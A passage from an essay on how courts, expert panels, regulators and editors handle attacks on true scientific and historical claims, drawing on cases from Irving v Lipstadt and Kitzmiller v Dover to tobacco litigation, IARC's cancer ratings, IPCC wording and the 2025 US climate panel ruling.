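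One reply is that a claim should be presumed true only after it has survived tests. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer had done so by the 1960s, whereas the claim that leaded petrol was safe had not in 1925. The presumption would then depend on the evidence, unlike Whately's. This seems right, but the judge would have to assess the evidence before placing the burden of proof, and the attacker will dispute that assessment.

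A judge can also ask challengers for less than full proof. Godden and Walton argue that rebutting a presumption should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite. A challenger might only have to give a specific reason that others can check, and the defender would then have to answer it. Marshall and Warren could have met this burden early on, because they had found the bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs. A question about the weather in Minneapolis would not meet it. The rule gives less protection against an attacker who can produce many specific objections with little effort, so the judge may still need to limit their number.

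For products, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, which knows what it is selling and profits from the sales. A law could charge the company for the research but have someone independent carry it out. The 1925 conference instead wanted its investigation paid for "exclusively out of public funds", which kept the companies' money out of the committee's work but gave the government a reason to stop the research once the committee had reported.

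## Rules that courts have used

Unlike a newspaper reader who doubts a company's denials, a court can have the company's chairman questioned and its files opened. Cross-examination lets each side question the other's witnesses under oath. Compelled disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, makes each side hand over relevant private papers. A court also assigns the burden of proof and can sometimes make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. People defending true claims have won important cases this way, but the cigarette companies won for forty years under much the same rules.

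### Irving v Penguin and Lipstadt (2000)

In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called the British writer David Irving a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence to suit his politics. The University of Glasgow says that six of the book's 300-odd pages were about him. Irving sued Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel in England. *Irving V. Lipstadt* explains that an American court would have made him prove that she had recklessly disregarded the truth. English law presumed that her damaging statements were false, so she and Penguin had to prove them true.

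In *Trial Judgement*, the judge, Charles Gray, stressed that deciding what happened under the Nazis was a job for historians. But to show that Irving had misrepresented the evidence, the defence had to show what the evidence was. In practice, the main claim under attack was that the Nazis had gassed hundreds of thousands of Jews at Auschwitz.

As the trial went on, Irving concentrated on the roof of one underground room. The defence said that guards had killed some 500,000 people in this room by dropping poison pellets through holes in the roof. Irving produced a photograph of the collapsed roof in which he could see no holes, and said he would drop his case if anyone found them. The French denier Robert Faurisson had turned the same argument into a slogan, "No holes, no Holocaust". The reasoning is that if there were no holes, there was no gas chamber, so the witnesses lied and the rest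 of the history can't be trusted. In the transcript in PHDN's *Proceedings*, Irving told the court that Robert Jan van Pelt, the defence's expert on Auschwitz, had agreed that the room was the "pivotal point of the whole Holocaust allegation". The judge replied that he did not think van Pelt had agreed to that.

Van Pelt suggested that the Nazis had probably filled in the holes to hide what they had done. According to JTA, Irving replied that men in a panic would hardly have used cement to fill holes in a roof they were about to dynamite. Taken alone, that is quite a good objection.

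Gray accepted several objections of this kind, agreeing that the camp's plans and letters contain little clear evidence of gas chambers, that the poison might have been for fumigating clothes, and that some witnesses could have invented their stories. But he found that the different kinds of evidence, taken together, were so strong that it would take "exceedingly powerful reasons" to reject them. As for the missing holes, the roof was too damaged for anyone to tell easily whether it had once had them, while witnesses had described the pellets going in and a survivor had drawn the shafts. Weighing all this, he concluded that the photograph fell far short of a good reason to reject the other evidence.

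Irving also suggested that the witnesses had copied one another, which he called "cross-pollination". This objection was more serious, because copying would be a flaw shared by all the testimony. Gray found no evidence of copying, and noted that the accounts also fitted the documents.

The defence had to prove that Irving had misrepresented history on purpose, and it relied partly on the direction of his errors. Gray had seen no instance in which Irving misread the evidence to Hitler's disadvantage. If a careless historian makes ten independent mistakes, each equally likely to help or hurt Hitler, the chance that all ten help Hitler is 1 in 1,024. But a sincere admirer of Hitler might also make ten mistakes in his favour without noticing, so the direction of the errors is good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of dishonesty.

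Cross-examination helped to fill this gap. Irving had once said that the conclusions of a report by Fred Leuchter, a designer of execution equipment, were irrefutable. Leuchter had assumed that killing people takes more cyanide than killing lice, when it takes about one twenty-second as much. Under questioning, Irving agreed that the report was fundamentally flawed. When the defence asked why he had left out a policeman's testimony from Hitler's 1924 trial, he said it was too long to include, though it was only five pages. He also dismissed an inconvenient letter about the Auschwitz ovens as a forgery, but had kept using a forged document about deaths in Dresden despite mounting evidence against it. Gray treated such double standards as further evidence that Irving was manipulating the record.

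The defendants won in April 2000 without proving all their accusations. For example, they had not shown that Irving kept a self-portrait by Hitler over his desk, or that he broke an agreement with a Moscow archive. Irving might have won if one unproved accusation had been enough to lose the case, as one dropped argument can be in a school debate. But a 1952 statute allowed the defence to succeed if the unproved accusations added little to the harm that the proved ones did to his reputation.

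The defence took a lot of work and money. In *The real cost of free speech* (Times Higher Education), the historian Richard Evans recalled that he and two doctoral students spent 18 months going through Irving's books and speeches. The defence's five experts wrote more than 2,000 pages. Law Gazette reported that the fees of Penguin's solicitors were approaching £2 million, and that Lipstadt's firm was not charging for its legal work. Davies's *Skeleton Argument of the Claimant* records that the court ordered Irving to pay the defendants' costs, but according to New Statesman, Penguin had little chance of recovering them. Irving went bankrupt in 2002.

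Because he sued, Irving also had to give the defence his letters, recordings of his speeches and a diary that he estimated at 20 million words. Nobody could have made him hand over the diary if he had kept writing about the roof without suing.

### Kitzmiller v Dover (2005)

In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, resolved to make pupils aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of intelligent design, the idea that living things are too complex to have arisen without a designer. Administrators read a statement lasting about a minute to biology classes. Eleven parents sued, arguing that the board was promoting religion.

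Michael Behe, a biochemist and the board's main scientific witness, argued that some biological systems stop working if they lose any part, so they could not have evolved one step at a time. Education Week (2005) reported that Kenneth Miller, a biologist who testified for the parents, gave the immune system as an example of a system that works well with parts missing. Behe had written in 1996 that the scientific literature had no answer to how the immune system arose. In cross-examination, the parents' lawyer, Eric Rothschild, showed him 58 peer-reviewed papers, nine books and several textbook chapters on the subject. Behe replied that they did not answer his question. He had not read most of them, but he doubted that they contained the detailed account of mutation and selection he wanted.

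In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, Judge John Jones (2005) concluded that the argument for intelligent design depended on a "scientifically unreasonable burden of proof" for evolution. Behe later called the pile of papers presented in court theatre and complained that he had had no chance to read it. He had a point, since a stack of papers is not an argument and an attacker could produce one too. But he should probably have read more of the literature before saying that it had no answer.

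Behe's answers to other questions did more damage. He agreed that his definition of science, which included intelligent design, would also include astrology. He and another witness had proposed testing whether bacteria in a laboratory could evolve the whip-like tail that many bacteria use to swim, but neither had run the test. They were demanding a kind of evidence for evolution that they had not sought for their own view.

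Jones also refused to treat a problem for evolution as evidence for design, because both could be wrong. That rule removes much of the benefit of attacking a theory without offering another explanation. Compelled disclosure also helped, because it gave the parents' lawyers drafts of the textbook the board had recommended. The drafts showed that the publisher had replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words with "intelligent design" shortly after the Supreme Court banned the teaching of creationism as science in 1987.

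After a six-week trial, Judge Jones struck down the policy in a 139-page opinion, and a newly elected board did not appeal. Witold Walczak, one of the parents' lawyers, points out in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2025) that a Republican president had appointed Jones. The parents' legal bill was more than $2 million, and the district agreed to pay about $1 million of it.

### Ethyl Corp. v EPA (1976)

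When the EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, Ethyl and other companies sued, disputing the agency's claim that lead from exhaust endangered public health. Some suggested that the agency needed a single study that settled the matter. The agency had no such study, but it had many that pointed to a danger, each with weaknesses.

The companies won at first, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the limits in January 1975 (Environmental Law Reporter, *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*). In *Setting Environmental Standards*, Fishbein (1975) summed up the court's complaint as a lack of definite proof that lead had made a substantial part of the population ill.

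The full D.C. Circuit reheard *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* and reversed the result in March 1976, by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the law allowed the agency to act against anything that "will endanger" health, and that people can be in danger before anyone is hurt. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that scientific evidence is cumulative by nature. If one study were usually enough, nobody would need to do the others. The court therefore asked whether all the evidence together gave the agency a rational basis for its decision. It declined to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", in a passage quoted by the Environmental Law Reporter.

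The court assessed the evidence as a whole, but it also deferred to an expert agency applying a law meant to prevent harm, and it limited its refusal to cases of that kind. The same deference might have protected the agency if it had wrongly decided that lead was safe. In this case the agency was right, but the companies had still gained more than two years of uncertainty over whether the limits would stand.

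### Daubert, Joiner and the expert's method

An injured person who sues a chemical company usually needs an expert to testify that the chemical can cause the injury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Judges could ask whether others had tested the theory, whether it had gone through peer review, how often the method gave wrong answers, and whether other scientists accepted it. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* traces the modern rule on experts to this case and two later ones, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*.

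The rule can protect a true claim. In *Daubert*, the defender was the company that sold Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients had failed to show that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of old data. An appeals court eventually excluded their testimony, but strict rules on experts came too late to keep the drug on sale. The company had stopped selling it in 1983 because of the burden of lawsuits. Regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

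*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is harder to judge. Robert Joiner, an electrician, developed lung cancer after working with transformer fluid that contained PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. He also smoked and had a family history of the disease, as the LSU Law Center's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* notes, so he argued that PCBs had contributed to his cancer. The companies challenged the studies his experts relied on one at a time. In the mouse studies, researchers had injected infant mice with huge doses of PCBs. Lung cancer deaths at an Italian factory were higher than expected, but the investigators were unwilling to attribute them to PCBs. The increase at an American factory was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study did not mention PCBs, and workers in a Japanese study had been exposed to other carcinogens.

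In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, the trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that he was entitled to. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and an expert's opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with that part of the ruling. He pointed out that the experts had never claimed that any one study was enough. They had relied on all the studies together, while the trial judge had examined them one by one and found each insufficient.

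Stevens was right about the method, but the companies may still have deserved to win. A study of men who worked with mineral oil provides almost no evidence about PCBs, so adding it to the others barely changes the odds. The majority allowed a trial judge to reject this particular combination of studies, but did not forbid experts from combining studies. It also left open whether related chemicals called furans and dioxins had contributed to Joiner's cancer.

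### Milward v Acuity (2011)

Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked with products containing benzene and developed a rare leukaemia called APL. Scientists broadly agreed that benzene causes acute myeloid leukaemia, which includes APL. The manufacturers attacked the claim that benzene causes APL in particular, and stressed the lack of statistically significant studies.

That demand was nearly impossible to meet. APL makes up roughly a tenth of acute myeloid leukaemia cases, so researchers would need about ten times as many workers to study it with the same precision. Milward's expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, instead combined evidence about how benzene damages chromosomes, how the leukaemias develop and how often exposed workers fall ill. The trial judge excluded his testimony after finding each line of evidence inadequate.

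In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reversed the lower court's decision, holding that an inference from all the evidence can be reliable even if no single line of evidence supports it. The court later corrected the wording of its opinion to acknowledge that some of the evidence, "although not statistically significant was consistent with causality".

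Lawyers who defend companies disliked the decision. National Law Review's *Rejecting Milward* (2012) argued that weighing the evidence is "no methodology at all", and *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702 First Circuit* (2024) called the case "wayward". Their complaint has some force, because an expert who says "I considered everything" gives the other side nothing to check. But a court can require the expert to explain how much each study counts and what finding would change the conclusion, without testing each study separately.

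Milward still lost, because he also had to prove that benzene had caused his own leukaemia. Midpage's *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corp* records that he had no admissible expert left on that point when the court decided his second appeal, five years after the first.

### The 2023 change to Rule 702

Since 1 December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the American rule on expert testimony, has stated that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony is "more likely than not" to meet the rule's requirements, including that the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* describes this as a clarification. Before the amendment, some judges had left doubts about an expert's method for the jury to settle.

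The burden formally applies equally to both sides, but it probably affects plaintiffs more because they usually can't prove causation without an expert. *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* (Debrosse and Patterson, 2025) describes opponents' fear that judges would take over the jury's job. The new wording does not ban experts from weighing studies together, but a judge who already dislikes that method can now exclude it more easily.

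Appeals courts have generally adopted the stricter reading of the amended Rule 702. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, count arguably ten federal circuits that apply the rule as its drafters intended. In 2025, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for a man's lymphoma, because he had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause. An article summarised in Lawyers for Civil Justice's *The Early Returns Are In* also finds a major effect, but Mickus co-wrote that article, and both accounts come from the defence side. They describe what appeals courts require and don't measure how many more experts trial judges exclude. The new wording also doesn't always change the outcome. Proskauer cites a pet food case in which an Illinois court considered it and still admitted the plaintiffs' experts.

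According to Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the rules committee that drafted the amendment rejected a proposal to make forensic experts, who mostly testify for prosecutors, show through empirical studies that their methods are accurate.

### How the cigarette companies won, and then lost

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. By one published count, they filed more than 800 claims over the next forty years and won only two at trial, and appeals courts overturned both. The plaintiffs could cross-examine witnesses and demand documents, and for most of that time the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supported them.

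One reason was the burden of proof, which required a smoker to show that cigarettes had caused his own cancer and often that he had not knowingly accepted the risk. The companies could argue both that smoking had not been proved dangerous and that its dangers were common knowledge. Courts allowed both arguments, though they were hard to reconcile, and either could win the case. In 1988 a jury found Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, 80 per cent responsible for her illness and awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award, and her family dropped the case in 1992, nine years after it began.

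Depositions and disclosure are intended to bring out the truth, but R. J. Reynolds used them to make true claims more expensive to defend. In a 1988 memo, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for the company, explained that its aggressive use of both had made cases ruinously expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers. Paraphrasing General Patton, he wrote that the company had won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

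In the 1990s, tobacco companies faced richer opponents. State governments sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the companies couldn't argue that these plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. Leaks, and then a suit by Minnesota, made millions of pages of internal documents public. In 1999 the federal government sued under a racketeering law, alleging a long-running fraud.

Scientific evidence could prove that cigarettes cause cancer, but proving fraud also required evidence of what the companies knew and intended, which their own documents provided. In 1963, for example, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Objections used against cancer research, such as flaws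 in a study or pollution as another cause, did not apply to Yeaman's memo.

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against tobacco companies. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her finding that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for 50 years. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She did not hold Liggett liable.

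The case took seven years and included a nine-month trial, 84 live witnesses and more than 1,000 court orders. The remedy was modest by comparison. The government had wanted the companies to surrender $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled that out before Kessler decided the case. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, and they fought over the wording until the first ones appeared in November 2017.

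Compelled disclosure also works only if the documents survive and the court can see them. The tobacco companies had passed some scientific work through their lawyers so they could claim it was confidential legal advice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court found during the case that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had broken an order to preserve evidence, and it fined the company $2.75 million. Companies that have learned from this may keep fewer written records.

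### Why criminal courts permit attacks on true claims

A criminal defence lawyer may raise doubt about a claim that he knows to be true. Justice White wrote in *United States v. Wade* (1967) that a defence lawyer need present nothing, and that if he can confuse a witness, "even a truthful one", he normally will.

Billy Joe Wade was accused of robbing a bank, and two employees picked him out of a line-up while his lawyer was absent. In *United States v. Wade*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had a right to have his lawyer there. Justice Byron White dissented from much of the decision. He did not want to extend defence lawyers' role into police investigations, because their duty to their clients often has little to do with finding the truth. But he accepted that role at trial because it helps prevent the conviction of innocent people.

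The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court that weighs the two errors accordingly should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Attacking honest witnesses can also be useful, because an honest witness can be mistaken. Eyewitnesses had misidentified about two thirds of the first 375 convicted Americans cleared by DNA evidence. A lawyer who questioned only the witnesses he disbelieved would miss many of these errors.

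The prosecution usually has far more money than the defendant, and it can call on the police and their laboratories. Letting the defence raise objections with little effort offsets some of that advantage. A lawyer still may not knowingly present false testimony, and a verdict of "not guilty" doesn't mean the accusation was false.

These reasons don't carry over to a cigarette company. It was usually richer than the smoker suing it, and wrongly clearing its product could lead to many more deaths than wrongly warning people about it. It was also speaking to the public, who could easily take "not proved" to mean "probably safe".

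### What selected cases can show

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often a rule works. Lipstadt had a publisher willing to spend millions, lawyers who worked without pay and unusually strong evidence. An author with equally good evidence and no money might have withdrawn the book, and few people would have heard about it. Judges also decided Irving and Kitzmiller without juries and wrote long explanations, which makes the reasoning easy to study but may make the cases unusual.

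The disputes over scientific evidence allow a better comparison, because different courts ruled on largely the same evidence.

| Case | Ruling under the stricter approach | Ruling when judges weighed the evidence together |
|---|---|---|
| Ethyl | Three-judge panel, 1975: rejected the lead limits | Full appeals court, 1976: upheld them |
| Joiner | Trial court, with the Supreme Court's approval in 1997: excluded the experts | Appeals court, 1996: admitted them |
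| Milward | Trial court, 2009: excluded the expert | Appeals court, 2011: admitted him |

A difference in the evidence can't explain these reversals. The rule may explain them, but so may the judges' prior views, since someone who already thinks that lead is dangerous will find it easier to accept a rule under which the EPA wins. In the tobacco cases, by contrast, the adversarial rules stayed broadly the same while the plaintiffs' money, their legal claims and the available documents changed, so the rules alone can't account for the companies' forty years of victories.

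It is also hard to tell which rulings were correct. Later research vindicated the EPA on lead, but nobody can establish what caused either man's cancer in *Joiner* or *Milward*. Counting every decision, as the consultancy CRA did for 1,314 rulings on experts in patent damages cases between 2015 and 2024, would at least avoid selecting only the famous ones. Such a count can measure how often judges exclude experts, but not how often the excluded experts were right. To learn that, researchers could give mock jurors the same evidence under randomly assigned rules, using disputes where the answer is already known.

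## Rules that expert panels, regulators and editors have used

Most disputes about science never reach a court. Governments ask panels of experts what the evidence shows, and most people hear the answer from journalists or look it up. Panels and editors can rarely force anyone to hand over private documents, so their rules mostly concern who gets to judge, what counts as enough evidence, and how much coverage each side gets.

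### The 1964 committee on smoking

In July 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, called a meeting to plan a review of the evidence on smoking. Medical charities, doctors, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute sent representatives. They compiled a list of more than 150 scientists, and any organisation could strike off any name without giving a reason. They also removed anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry chose ten members from the remaining names. Donald Shopland, who worked on the Surgeon General's reports for decades, told the Cancer History Project that two tobacco representatives had also helped to draw up the original criteria.

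The veto made it hard for the companies to call the committee biased later, since they had accepted every member. But it also ruled out the people who knew the evidence best, such as Doll and Wynder, because they had publicly said what they thought of it. Herman Kraybill, the first choice for staff director, lost the job after telling a newspaper that the evidence suggested tobacco was a health hazard. The committee could still do its work because a good statistician or pathologist can judge cancer studies without having run any, and because there were 150 names to choose from for ten places. The same rule would work badly in a small field where every specialist has already published a conclusion.

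According to National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles with the help of over 150 consultants. It accepted that statistics alone can't prove that one thing causes another, and named five criteria for deciding when an association is causal:

- Consistency: whether different studies, using different methods, find the same association. The committee had 29 studies that looked back at the habits of lung cancer patients, as well as the seven that had followed large groups of men.
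- Strength: how much the risk differs. Average smokers had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least twenty times.
- Specificity: how closely the exposure goes with one particular disease.
- Temporal relationship: whether the exposure comes before the disease.
- Coherence: whether the association fits what else scientists know, for example that the risk rises with years of smoking and falls after people quit.

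The strength of an association matters because a weak one is much easier to explain away. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what properties such a gene would need. Suppose it multiplies the risk of cancer by 20, and that 90 per cent of smokers carry it but only 10 per cent of non-smokers do. If people without the gene have a risk of 1, the average risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1 among smokers and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 among non-smokers. Smokers would then have about six times the risk of non-smokers, which is still less than the ninefold difference the gene would have to explain.

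However dangerous the gene is, it can't produce a ninefold difference unless it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. It would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones, and less common in people who had managed to quit. Nobody had found such a gene. Cornfield's argument didn't rule one out, but it turned a remark that took Fisher almost no effort into a specific claim that he would have had to defend.

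The committee wrote that none of its criteria was "an all-sufficient basis for judgment". Austin Bradford Hill, who expanded the list to nine in 1965, added that none was strictly required either. Temporal order is surely an exception, since a cause can't come after its effect. An attacker therefore couldn't refute a causal claim just by showing that the evidence failed one of the other criteria. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had objected on grounds of specificity, arguing that smoking was linked to suspiciously many diseases. But smoke contains thousands of chemicals and affects most of the body, so we would expect it to cause more than one disease.

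The weakness of this method is that nobody said how much each criterion should count. Two honest panels could disagree about the same studies, and coherence is vague enough for a determined panel to find it almost anywhere. The 1964 committee does seem to have used its criteria to withhold causal conclusions as well as to reach them. It reported that smokers died more often of coronary heart disease but did not conclude that smoking was the cause. It also mistakenly called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, which the Surgeon General corrected only in 1988.

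According to the National Library of Medicine, the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 per cent in 1958 to 78 per cent in 1968. The committee probably contributed to this rise, but it is hard to say how much because warnings on packets began in the same period.

### The cancer agency's rules

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), has turned this kind of joint judgment into something closer to a formula. Its panels rate three kinds of evidence separately: studies of people, studies of animals, and evidence about the mechanism, meaning how the substance might cause cancer. They then combine the ratings. In simplified form, the rules since 2019 are:

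| Group | Label | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence of the mechanism in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
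| 3 | Not classifiable | None of them |

A substance can therefore reach group 2A even if no single kind of evidence would have put it there. An attacker who criticises the human studies must still answer the other two kinds. Because the agency publishes the rules in advance, critics can check whether a panel followed them. This partly answers the defence lawyers' complaint that weighing all the evidence is not a method.

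IARC handles interests differently from Terry. It bars people with a relevant financial interest from voting, but lets in scientists who have published on the substance and have views about it. Someone with valuable knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist" to answer questions, but does not draft the text on cancer or take part in the rating. Companies can send observers.

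In 2015 an IARC panel put the weedkiller glyphosate in group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans", and its maker, Monsanto, attacked the decision. One of the better criticisms of the panel concerned Christopher Portier, an invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental group and later became a paid consultant to lawyers suing the company. The rule kept Portier from voting, but that didn't satisfy the critics. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority decided that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. It had also considered unpublished studies submitted by companies, whereas IARC uses only public ones. Restricting a panel to public evidence stops a company from relying on data that nobody else can check, but it can also leave out good studies.

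### Fixed words for uncertainty

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Authors separately rate their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. In 2001 the panel said that most of the recent warming was "likely" due to greenhouse gases, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it said that human influence was "extremely likely" (at least 95 per cent) to be the main cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

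The vocabulary makes selective uncertainty harder because an author has to attach the doubt to a particular statement and say how large it is. Someone can still quote the most uncertain statement in a chapter, but a reader can look up the others. However, readers don't interpret the words as the panel intends. When David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities the IPCC's sentences expressed, the answers were too close to 50 per cent, though printing the numbers next to the words helped.

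The IPCC also requires chapter authors to answer every comment from outside reviewers, either by changing the text or by giving a valid scientific reason for leaving it alone. Each chapter has review editors, whom Dessler compares to journal editors, to check that this has been done. Dessler doubts that the 2025 climate report will go through a similar check when it is revised.

This rule gives critics a real hearing, but it takes a lot of work. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author. At ten minutes a comment, that is about 55 hours of work for each author, and an attacker could submit thousands more. The panel can cope partly because its authors may dismiss a bad comment in one sentence, and the person judging that reply is another scientist, who can tell whether it is enough.

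### Science courts and red teams

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, where experts would argue before a judge to settle the factual part of a public controversy. Politicians would still choose the policy. A presidential task force worked out the details in 1976. An advocate for each side would list the factual claims he was relying on, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on the disputed claims. The judges, distinguished scientists from neighbouring fields, would hear the arguments and publish their conclusions.

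Some of these rules are well designed. A party that has to list its claims can't rely only on asking questions, and a published list of what both sides accept would make it harder to dispute those points again later.

Nobody seems to have run a full science court on a live public dispute. The most serious attempt came in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers who feared that a high-voltage power line would harm their health. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed, and they and the power companies never agreed on terms. Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin expected this sort of trouble, because people often argue about facts when they really disagree about who should bear a risk.

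Taking part is also voluntary, and a party that gains from delay, or expects to lose, has little reason to agree. A cigarette company in 1960 would have been foolish to do so. And the format gives each side an advocate and equal time, so a spectator could easily conclude that the evidence was about even.

Steven Koonin revived the idea in 2017, proposing that a "red team" of critics write an attack on a major climate assessment and a "blue team" reply. Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, liked the proposal, but the White House stopped it. Companies and armies use red teams to find weaknesses in their own plans, and this works well when the critics want the plan to succeed. The climate proposal did not require critics to share that aim or to offer a better explanation of the warming.

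Supporters of red teams reply that scientists in a close-knit field go easy on one another. That can happen, and an outside critic can be useful. The physicist Richard Muller suspected that poorly placed weather stations and bad statistics had distorted the global temperature record. He founded a group called Berkeley Earth, funded partly by a foundation set up by the oil billionaire Charles Koch, to build a new record. In 2011 the group reported about the same warming as earlier records. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had criticised the weather stations for years, disputed the result, although he had promised to accept whatever Muller's group found.

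Muller's project probably achieved more than a debate would have, because he had to produce his own temperature record, which other people could attack.

### The ruling on the 2025 climate panel

In 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited Koonin and four others as something like a red team, but with no blue team. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that he picked them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

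The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees of outside advisers to meet in public, open their records and be fairly balanced in their points of view. In August 2025 two campaign groups sued over a five-member government panel. In their complaint, Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) argued that the government had chosen all five members for their scepticism and that none agreed with the scientific consensus. The government answered that the law did not apply to the panel. Judge William Young rejected that defence in September 2025 but refused to issue an emergency order against the panel.

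On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the department had broken the law. Harvard EELP, a university programme on environmental law, says it violated the rules on open meetings, open records, and fair balance and influence. Young doesn't appear to have had to work out what fair balance requires, because by then the government was arguing only that the case no longer mattered, as the department had dissolved the panel. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* quotes Young as writing that the defendants "ignore the allegations" about the violations. The ruling is therefore little help to a future court that has to decide how many dissenters a balanced panel should have.

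The remedy was mild. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the harm repaired once the government had released the panel's papers. He also dismissed the EPA from the case, finding no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. The report stayed on government websites.

The papers included useful evidence about the panel's connection to EPA rulemaking. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an email from April 2025 in which a political appointee told the panel that the EPA would "wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking". The appointee also offered members a place in conversations with the EPA. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* later quoted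 the EPA as saying that it "did not engage at all" with the panel. Both could be true if Energy Department staff handled all the communication, but the email makes the EPA's denial harder to believe.

In its final rule, in February 2026, the EPA cited "concerns raised by some commenters" as its reason for not relying on the report. The critics therefore got the report removed from the official justification, but the agency still repealed the endangerment finding. States, cities and campaigners have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts's blog, complained in mid-August that the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments. Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists the suit over the panel itself as ongoing.

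A government can also avoid the balance rule by hiring its advisers, because the law exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees. In July, Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that the administration had re-formed the office behind the National Climate Assessment and put a climate critic in charge.

Even a willing official would find the law hard to apply, because "fairly balanced" could mean equal numbers on each side or numbers in proportion to expert opinion. If one climate scientist in thirty holds a view, about 84 per cent of randomly drawn five-member panels would include nobody who holds it. A panel with two or three such members would badly mislead the public about what climate scientists think.

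### False balance in the news

False balance, a familiar problem in journalism, means giving two sides equal room when the evidence for them is very unequal. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and to the view that it was all natural.

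Balance appeals to editors because it protects them against accusations of bias and takes far less work than finding out who is right. Attackers can exploit this, because they need only one presentable spokesman to get half the airtime.

The BBC has a duty to be impartial and has been criticised more than once for how it handles that duty. In 2017 its *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer, who said that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. Temperatures had risen, and the interviewer didn't correct him. The regulator, Ofcom, ruled in 2018 that the BBC had broken rules on accuracy.

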